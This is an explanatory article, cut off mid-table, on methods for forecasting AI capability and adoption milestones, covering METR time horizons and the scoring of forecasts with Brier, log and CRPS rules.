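# Forecasting AI capability and adoption: causal economic models, expert surveys and prediction markets compared

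## AI milestones and four ways of forecasting them

An artificial intelligence (AI) forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a given ability, or how widely people will use them by a given date. Governments consult such forecasts when they plan, and technology companies rely on their own forecasts when they commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to data centres and chips. Most published forecasts come from one of four methods: a small economic model, a survey of experts, a prediction market, or the pooled judgment of many forecasters. The results can differ by decades, partly because forecasters really disagree and partly because people use the same phrase, such as "human-level AI", for different events.

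### Milestones and the rules that settle them

A *milestone* is a stated event or threshold in AI, with a rule for deciding whether and when AI has reached it. The decision under that rule is the *resolution*. *Capability milestones* concern what an AI system can do, while *adoption milestones* concern how much people use AI or how much money it earns.

One example of a capability milestone is "an AI system scores 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam", a set of very hard academic questions. The rule for deciding whether it has been reached must specify the version of the question set, whether the system may search the web, and whether the developer's own measurement counts or only an outside tester's. An example of an adoption milestone is "30 percent of US firms use AI". Its rule must specify the survey (such as the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses), the exact question (whether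 a firm used AI in the past two weeks or has ever used it), the release that counts, and whether firms are weighted by number of employees.

Even a carefully worded milestone can be disputed. The AI company Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires that capabilities be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI's own contribution plausibly account for the speed-up. In early November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted a new outside assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company had already crossed it. Few people could check this claim because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly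 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A capability can also exist long before it is widely adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its authors, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. US factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before it raised manufacturing productivity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

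Many capability milestones refer to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks make it easy to tell whether a forecast came true, but once scores get high enough, they no longer separate good systems from better ones. On one broad test of knowledge, scores rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, close to the expert level of about 90. A benchmark's successor has a different scale, so, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can join the two into one long trend or forecast scores on a test that does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one attempt to fix this by statistically combining many benchmarks into a single scale, though its units have no everyday meaning.

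### The four methods

A *causal economic model* is a small set of equations that derives a milestone's date from drivers such as investment, compute (computing power), prices and revenue. Many such models run through *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even though the hardware has not changed. In symbols,

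$$E(t) = \frac{I(t)}{P(t)} \times A(t),$$

where *I* is spending on training, *P* the price of a unit of computation and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. The first factor is the easier one to measure. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of training computation for leading systems at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The efficiency term is much harder, since companies keep their best techniques secret.

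The modeller then assumes that the milestone arrives when *E* reaches some level *E\**. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the wait is ln(*E\**/*E*₀)/ln *g* years, where *E*₀ is today's level. If *E\** is a thousand times today's level, the wait is three years at tenfold annual growth and a little over four at fivefold growth. Nobody knows *E\** or *g*, so the modeller draws thousands of values for each from a plausible range, calculates the date each time, and reports the spread of dates. More detailed models add feedback loops in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for more computation, and AI systems take over part of the research.

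The same formula shows that such models are sensitive to errors in *E\**. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, an error of a factor of ten in *E\** moves the date by one year. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by more than three years, and an uncertainty of six factors of ten covers two decades. A 2020 model that tied the threshold to the computing power of the human brain had this problem, because estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude. To include new information, the modeller changes a parameter, such as a growth rate, and reruns the equations, and anyone can trace how far the answer moved and why. The 2020 model gave a median of about 2050, while later analyses that put newer trend data into models of this kind gave central estimates around 2030. News that matches no variable in the equations, such as a new law, does not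 affect the forecast until somebody adds a variable for it.

An *expert survey* is a questionnaire that asks specialists for probabilities or dates, usually without any reward for accuracy. The organisers usually reduce the answers to a median. Experts can consider factors that no equation contains, and a large sample shows how much a field disagrees. But knowing how AI systems work is a different skill from forecasting, and respondents have no track record on events that have never happened. Surveys also can't reflect new information until the next round, so their figures can go out of date in between. In 2022, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060; a year later it was 2047.

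In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A contract that pays one dollar if the event happens by 31 December and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. Contracts on the same milestone with successive deadlines give a rough distribution over dates. Traders can profit by acting on news before others do, so prices can move within minutes. Markets work less well for distant events, because a stake stays locked up until the contract resolves. If traders can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, a dollar certain to arrive in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so even a certain event would appear to have a 61 percent chance. Few people trade long-dated contracts, so a single buyer can also move the price with little money.

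An *aggregated forecast* combines many forecasts into one. The inputs may be survey answers, tournament entries, or the running predictions on a platform such as Metaculus, where users compete for accuracy scores instead of money. The result can depend heavily on the formula used. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 2, 10 and 60 percent. The ordinary mean is 24 percent and the median is 10 percent. The mean of log odds, which is calculated by turning each probability *p* into ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), averaging the results and converting back, gives 13 percent. If the first forecaster says 0.02 percent instead of 2, the ordinary mean barely changes and the median stays the same, but the mean of log odds drops to 3 percent, because the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 is large in log odds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has good reason to be so confident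 and a weakness if not. The formula also can't handle forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent, because their log odds are not finite.

A platform's aggregate forecast can reflect news daily if users keep updating their forecasts. Outdated forecasts make the aggregate slower to change, so some platforms give recent ones more weight.

Some aggregates draw only on *superforecasters*, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project selected roughly the top 2 percent of its volunteers and had them work together. Most were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, which were mostly about world politics and had answers within about a year. On well-specified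 questions of that sort, their pooled forecasts can match or beat those of experts. These results don't establish whether the skill carries over to forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

That difference is one of *lead time*, the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Lead time is known from the start if a question has a fixed deadline, but for a question like "when will AI do this?", it is known only once the milestone arrives. Some studies of old predictions found, from limited data, that people placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were speaking. Such forecasts give little information about the date. The median forecast on Metaculus has not stayed a constant distance away, moving from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on a definition easier to meet than most.

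### The METR time horizon

Many recent forecasts rest on the *time horizon* that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reports for each system. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

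METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where too few succeed, an expert's estimate stands in, which was the case for 29 percent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for its probability of success *p* on a task of human length *t*:

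$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t .$$

At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. This number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works, which is usually much less than the human time. A two-hour time horizon also does not imply a 50 percent chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

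The original paper found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work with much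 longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. A plausible systematic error, however, could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly alike in difficulty for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

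Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such figures as proof that the METR chart badly overstates what AI can do. The gap is real, but OpenAI's figures and METR's chart cover different kinds of task, and METR itself warns against reading its chart as a measure of whole jobs. A forecast that AI will reach some time horizon is a forecast about METR's tasks, and concluding from it that research will be automated requires a further argument.

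### Two simple rivals

A forecasting method is worth using only if it beats two forecasts that take almost no effort. The "no change" forecast is that a quantity will stay where it is today or, for a single event, that the event will not happen before the deadline. The "continue the trend" forecast is that the quantity will keep growing at its recent rate.

In April 2025 the longest measured time horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than ten months later, and METR's central estimate for it was 12 hours. A forecast of "no change" would have given 110 minutes, the seven-month doubling just under 5 hours, and the 131-day doubling nearly 9. All three were too low, "no change" by far the most, and the seven-month forecast was at the very bottom of METR's interval. A forecaster in April 2025 did not yet have the 131-day figure, only the hint of a faster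 pace. To continue the trend, a forecaster therefore has to choose which period to base it on. Sarma and colleagues report that the longer trend pointed to AI agents that can carry out week-long projects arriving in the late 2020s, and the recent one to late 2026 or early 2027.

The competing forecasts often rank in the opposite order for adoption milestones. The share of firms that use a technology may barely move in three months, so a forecast of "no change" can be very hard to beat at that lead time.

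### Why the methods rarely compete cleanly

In practice, the four methods influence one another. Modellers cannot look up how much research AI could take over, so they often ask specialists and use the survey answers as inputs to their equations. Survey respondents have read the well-known models. Forecasters on a platform and traders in a market can check each other's numbers before they forecast or trade.

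The events of November 2026 show how closely connected these forecasters can be. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on the 5th. The next day Cotra, who wrote the brain-based model of 2020 and now works at METR, published an extrapolation from the assessment, with comments from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project maintains its own model of AI timelines, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) records that a METR researcher had published a simplified version of it. Within weeks Kokotajlo said publicly that he now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. One partly redacted report had thus changed several forecasts that a reader might have counted separately.

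Investment is another source of circularity. Companies invest because they expect powerful AI, and causal economic models treat that investment as a driver, so an early date from such a model partly repeats what the companies already believed. Sarma and colleagues note the circularity in the companies' own claims, yet they also treat the shift towards earlier dates across "independent" methods as a stronger signal than any one method could give. That seems too generous, because forecasts that draw on the same chart and the same spending figures can all be wrong together.

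A fair comparison would need forecasts from each method on the same milestone, with the same resolution rule and lead time, made by people who had not seen one another's answers. Almost no published case meets all these conditions.

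## How forecasts of milestones are scored

Forecasts can be compared using a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some plausible formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes that an event has a 10 percent chance and reports *p* can then expect a score of 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

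### Probabilities

Suppose that Ana gives a milestone a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of the year and Ben gives it 20 percent. The *Brier score* of a forecast *p* is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where *o* is 1 if the milestone arrives and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln *p* if the milestone arrives and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

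| | Ana (5%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the milestone arrives | 0.9025 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Expected Brier score if the true chance is 10% | 0.0925 | 0.1000 |
| Log score if the milestone arrives | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| Expected log score if the true chance is 10% | −0.346 | −0.362 |

Ben scores better than Ana only if the milestone is reached. If the true chance is 10 percent, Ana can expect a better score than Ben under both rules, but someone who forecast 10 percent could expect to beat them both, with expected scores of 0.09 and −0.325.

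To see why honesty pays, let *q* be the probability that a forecaster really believes. His or her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is *p* = *q*, and any other report makes the expected score worse by its squared distance from *q*. Ana is 5 percentage points from *q*, so her expected score is worse by 0.0025. Ben is 10 points away, so his is worse by 0.01. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is positive when *p* < *q* and negative when *p* > *q*, so it is also highest at the honest report, *p* = *q*.

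Two proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two mistaken forecasters is better. Suppose Ana forecasts 5 percent, Ben forecasts 20 percent, and the true chance is 12 percent. Ana has the better expected Brier score, but Ben has the better expected log score, because the log score depends on ratios and Ana's forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4. They would tie on the Brier score if the true chance were 12.5 percent, and on the log score if it were 11.0 percent. The log score also penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events, but it doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1 percent or above 99.9 percent.

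Both rules score a forecast against the recorded outcome, and the record is sometimes wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions error rates of 1 to 5 percent when software resolves questions by searching the web. If 2 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, someone who is certain that a milestone won't arrive gets the best expected score by reporting a 2 percent chance that it will.

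### Dates and quantities

A forecaster who is asked for a date or a quantity can give a whole distribution. Let *F*(*s*) be the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time *s*. If it arrives at time *t*, the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,t) = \int \big(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\big)^2\, ds,$$

where the indicator **1** is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. At each *s*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of the forecast "it will arrive by *s*". The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. An honest *F* minimises the expected value of each one and so of the total, which makes the CRPS proper too. For dates, its unit is time: someone who names a single year with certainty and is three years out scores 3.

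Suppose Ana and Ben extend their forecasts to later years, and the milestone arrives in year 3. Using one deadline per year roughly approximates the integral.

| Deadline | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 5% | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| End of year 2 | 15% | 40% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |
| End of year 3 | 30% | 60% | 0.4900 | 0.1600 |
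| End of year 4 | 50% | 75% | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | 0.7650 | 0.4225 |

The log score for a date is ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the forecast's probability density and *t* is the date the milestone was reached. In this example, it depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to year 3. Ana gave it 15 percent, for a score of −1.90, and Ben gave it 20 percent, for a score of −1.61. The log score gives no credit for probability placed on nearby years, while the CRPS gives partial credit.

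### Calibration, discrimination and skill

Forecasters are *calibrated* if, of the events to which they give 30 percent, about 30 percent happen, and likewise for every other probability. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The average Brier score over many questions combines the two:

$$\text{average Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + b(1-b),$$

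where *b* is the share of the events that happened. To calculate the other terms, group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the groups' frequencies and *b*.

If ten of 100 milestones arrive, *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.09. If Ana gives every milestone a 5 percent chance, her calibration error is 0.0025, her discrimination is zero and her score is 0.0925. Carla gives a 40 percent chance to 20 of the milestones, eight of which arrive, and a 2.5 percent chance to the other 80, two of which arrive. She is perfectly calibrated, her discrimination is 0.0225 and her score is 0.0675. Someone who gives every milestone a 10 percent chance is also perfectly calibrated, but has zero discrimination and a score of 0.09.

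In a small sample, the more useful forecaster can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the winner, and half a percent to each of the rest. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20 percent of the favourites win rather than 10 percent, but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.85 against 0.99 when summed over all 100 cardinals.

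A common way to test the calibration of forecasts of dates and quantities is to find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome falls. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. Prieto (2023) used this test in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* to look for bias towards fast or slow progress.

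A raw score is hard to interpret alone, so the *skill score* compares it with the score of a simple baseline forecast. It is 1 − *S*/*S*ᵣ, where *S* is the forecaster's average score and *S*ᵣ the baseline's, on a scale such as the Brier score where zero is perfect. Against a baseline of 50 percent for every milestone, which always scores 0.25, Ana's expected skill is 63 percent and Ben's is 60 percent. Against the "no change" forecast, which gives every milestone a probability of zero, Ana's is 7.5 percent and Ben's is zero, because his forecast of 20 percent is as far from the true probability of 10 percent as the baseline is. Most published comparisons use the 50 percent baseline. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a Brier score of 0.182 for the platform's main aggregate on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is a skill of 27 percent against that baseline. It is harder to tell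 whether the aggregate would beat the "no change" forecast, but that comparison is more relevant for milestones that seldom arrive on time.

The average margin between two forecasters' scores is a better basis for comparing them than how often one beats the other. Muehlbacher pointed out in a comment on Prieto's analysis that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice, which gives each sum its true probability, beats a uniform forecast only two times in three. The uniform forecast scores better when the dice show one of the rarer sums, because it gives those sums a higher probability.

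Metaculus' *peer score* is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If Ana and Ben are the only two forecasters, Ben gets +139 and Ana −139 if the milestone arrives, and Ana gets +17 and Ben −17 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 10 percent, Ana's expected score is +1.6. The rule is proper because a forecaster's report doesn't change the others' log scores. But peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a forecaster may score well only because the others were weak.

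All these comparisons become unreliable when forecasters answer different questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 would benefit from skipping every question whose true probability lies between 10 and 90 percent, even if they knew that probability exactly. The mix of questions also changes how much each skill affects the average. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, half the events have a 5 percent chance and half have a 50 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the rest averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, averaging about 0.10. Important AI milestones with short deadlines are often rare events, so an average Brier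 score can hide skill at forecasting them.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly renewed test of language models' forecasts, requires an answer to every question and fills gaps with a standard forecast. Its leaderboard now uses the *Brier Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, with 50 for an uninformed guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that this does not change the rankings. The leaderboard also adjusts scores for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and newer AI systems answer different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this makes the comparison between superforecasters and newer systems partly an extrapolation. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an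 interest in the result.

A forecast that scores worse than another may still be useful when the two are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built on language models on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system scored slightly worse than the market's prices, but a combination of the two scored better than the prices alone.

### One snapshot or a question's whole life

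The score of a forecast that changes over time depends on when it is scored. Suppose a milestone has a deadline 100 days away and arrives on the last day. A survey taken on day 1 gives it a 20 percent chance. A prediction market stays at 5 percent for the first 40 days, then trades at 50 percent for 30 days and at 90 percent for the last 30. The survey's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64 every day. The market's score is worse on day 1, at 0.9025, but much better on the last day, at 0.01. Its average over all 100 days is 0.44, which is also better than the survey's. But if the market had stayed at 5 percent until news arrived ten days before the deadline, then traded at 90 percent, its average would have been 0.81, worse than the survey's.

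Which score to use depends on the purpose. To learn whether experts or traders understand AI better, a reader should compare the survey with the market price on the day of the survey, when both had the same lead time and the same news. The average score over time is more suitable for someone who will consult the forecast every day, because it reflects the market's updates. Comparing closing prices with an old survey mostly measures the value of the news in between. The comparison also requires forecasts recorded at the time, since experts can't reliably say afterwards what they would have predicted.

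Prieto scored the Metaculus aggregate when each question closed. Muehlbacher thought this was "a bit unfair" because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Muehlbacher suggested using time-averaged scores instead. Karger and colleagues asked many of their questions with eight different deadlines, from a week to ten years after the forecast, to separate the effect of lead time.

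Time-averaging can make a proper rule improper if a question can resolve early. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, averaged Brier scores over the days until resolution when Sempere and Lawsen studied it. They considered an event with a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves "no" at the end of the year. A forecaster reports *p* for two weeks and, if nothing has happened, zero for the other fifty. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole record, and if not, they are only 2 weeks of 52. The expected score is

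$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\, p^2,$$

which is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.74, so a forecaster who believes 10 percent should say 74. Many AI milestones have this shape, since they can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. Metaculus does this by continuing to count the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date, with a score of zero for each. Its forecasters can therefore be right and still get a small score.

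### Milestones that have not arrived

Many forecasts about AI have no deadline, or one that is decades away. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived, while the rest are pending, can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose Ana gives a 5 percent chance and Ben a 20 percent chance to each of 100 milestones with a 2030 deadline, and the true chance of each is 10 percent. If four have arrived by 2026 and only those are scored, Ben has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.64 to Ana's 0.9025. If ten have arrived by the deadline and all 100 are scored, Ana does better, with 0.0925 to Ben's 0.10. Early scoring counts the milestones that arrived quickly and leaves out those that are slower or never arrive, so it makes people who expected fast progress look better than they are.

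In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each one's exact probability. The forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the day he collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. He proposes counting only questions whose deadline has passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record, or collecting a distribution over dates from the start.

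A similar mistake is to wait for a breakthrough and then check who predicted it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome before scoring them biases the result, even if the forecasts are calibrated. If only the milestones that were reached are scored, Ben always beats Ana, and someone who gives every milestone a 99 percent chance beats them both.

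Early resolution can also distort the forecasts themselves. Forecasters who want points soon have a reason to overstate the chance of an early "yes", because a "no" may take years to confirm. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who described this incentive on a question about antitrust suits. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that forecasts on Metaculus are substantially higher when the event can happen early. An analyst who scores only resolved questions might miss this inflation, because those questions over-represent "yes" outcomes and so make forecasts look too low.

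A full distribution over dates allows a fair score at any time. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, stop the CRPS at the present date τ:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_\tau(F,t) = \int_0^{\tau} \big(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\big)^2\, ds .$$

If the milestone has not arrived, the indicator is zero throughout, and the score is the sum of the squared probabilities that the forecaster gave for arrival by each deadline so far. The matching log score is ln *f*(*t*) for a milestone that has arrived and ln(1 − *F*(τ)) for one that has not. Both rules are proper for the part of the forecast up to τ. They also work if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, in which case *F* levels off below 100 percent.

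If two years of the four-year forecasts above pass without the milestone, Ana's score is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025 and Ben's is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. On the log score, Ana has ln 0.85 = −0.16 and Ben has ln 0.60 = −0.51, so Ana is clearly ahead on both. If the milestone then arrives in year 3, the first score rises to 0.515 for Ana and 0.36 for Ben by the end of that year, and Ben takes the lead. A provisional score fairly measures the forecast so far, but it can't test a forecaster's beliefs about later years.

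Taggart and colleagues tested these rules on 10,000 simulated product failures. One forecaster had the most information and used it correctly, while a rival with the same information always expected failures too soon. After four months, about a fifth of the products had failed. On those products alone, the biased rival scored better, with an average CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315. Cutting the CRPS off at six months and including every product ranked them correctly, with 0.232 for the better forecaster and 0.275 for the rival. The cut-off still matters when forecasters have different faults. A well-informed forecaster who always expected failures too late beat a less informed, unbiased one with a six-month cut-off but lost with a twelve-month cut-off.

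Another compromise, scoring the milestones that have arrived with the full CRPS and the rest only up to today, isn't proper because it applies a different test depending on the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a forecast should be cut off in the same way as the observation before it is scored. The paper extends this to cut-offs that vary at random from case to case, provided that the cut-off carries no hidden information about when the event would have come. AI benchmarks can easily violate that condition. If the maintainers retire a test because AI systems are close to solving it, the cut-off is a sign that the milestone was near.

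Many surveys publish only a median date. A median can be scored provisionally by replacing any forecast or actual date later than the scoring date τ with τ, then measuring the distance between the two. But if a milestone hasn't arrived by 2026, medians of 2047 and 2060 both become 2026 and get the same score. No valid provisional score exists for a mean date, because two forecasters can give the same probabilities for every year up to τ and still have different means. Organisers who want to learn something from a survey within a few years should therefore also ask for probabilities at near dates.

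Until questions from markets and forecasting platforms resolve, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This gives quick feedback, and crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as a deadline approaches. But this method would be useless for comparing a market with a survey, because the market's latest price would always get a perfect score.

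### Many questions, one common cause

It takes many questions to tell two decent forecasters apart, even when the questions are independent. If the true chance is always 10 percent, Ana's average lead over Ben is 0.0075 Brier points per question, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.09. They would need about 580 questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors. Over ten questions, Ben would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

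AI milestones are far from independent. A better training method, a collapse in investment or a ban on chip exports would move benchmark scores, revenue and adoption together. If the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions is ρ, then *n* questions carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred questions are worth fewer than five, and no number of further questions of the same kind would bring the total above five. In the extreme case, a single breakthrough with a 10 percent chance brings all 100 milestones or none. A forecaster who correctly gives each one 10 percent will then look badly calibrated whatever happens.

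Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) explains that contests on one event, or on several that depend on the same cause, tend to favour the most extreme forecaster. Someone who believes an event has a 50 percent chance can't win by saying so if rivals report 10 and 90 percent. A contest with few questions can also reward misreporting, even when the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 competitors, in which one forecaster knew the true distributions. By misstating the spread of two distributions, this forecaster could raise the chance of a top-three place from 13.5 to 17.3 percent.

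Metaculus gives lower weight to highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Nguyen and Fithian do the same with related tasks when they use proper scores to compare ways of estimating METR's time horizons. This weighting keeps a cluster of near-identical questions from dominating the total, but it doesn't add independent evidence. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with fresh forecasts for each, so that one election or technical surprise affects only one test.

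### Forecasts that depend on a policy or scenario

Some forecasts apply only under a condition, such as "if governments require licences for large training runs, this milestone has a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030". If governments never require licences, this forecast can't be scored. When a second forecast covers the case without licences, at most one of the two can be scored. Governments usually want to know the difference between the two forecasts, but that difference can't be observed.

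Forecasts from causal economic models are hard to score when they give a date for each of several spending paths and actual spending follows none of them. Researchers can put the actual spending figures into the model's equations and calculate a new date. This tests the equations, but it gives the model information that other forecasters did not have when they made their forecasts.

A fairer method is to ask for the probability of each scenario too. Suppose a model's forecast for a milestone is 20 percent if investment keeps growing and 5 percent if it stalls, and its builders put the chance of continued growth at one in three. The overall forecast is ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 5 = 10 percent, which anyone can score at the deadline. Karger and colleagues have language models forecast every combination of two events: both, neither, only the first, or only the second. Doing this for a policy and a milestone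 would give four forecasts that can be scored whether or not the policy is adopted. The chance of the milestone given the policy is then the probability of both divided by the total probability of the policy. A policy can still be associated with slower progress without having caused it, for instance if governments act only after investment has begun to fall.

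## Surveys of AI researchers about when machines will do given tasks

Some forecasts from expert surveys are now old enough to check against events. The largest set comes from four surveys of machine-learning researchers that share many questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers the 2019 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

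| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
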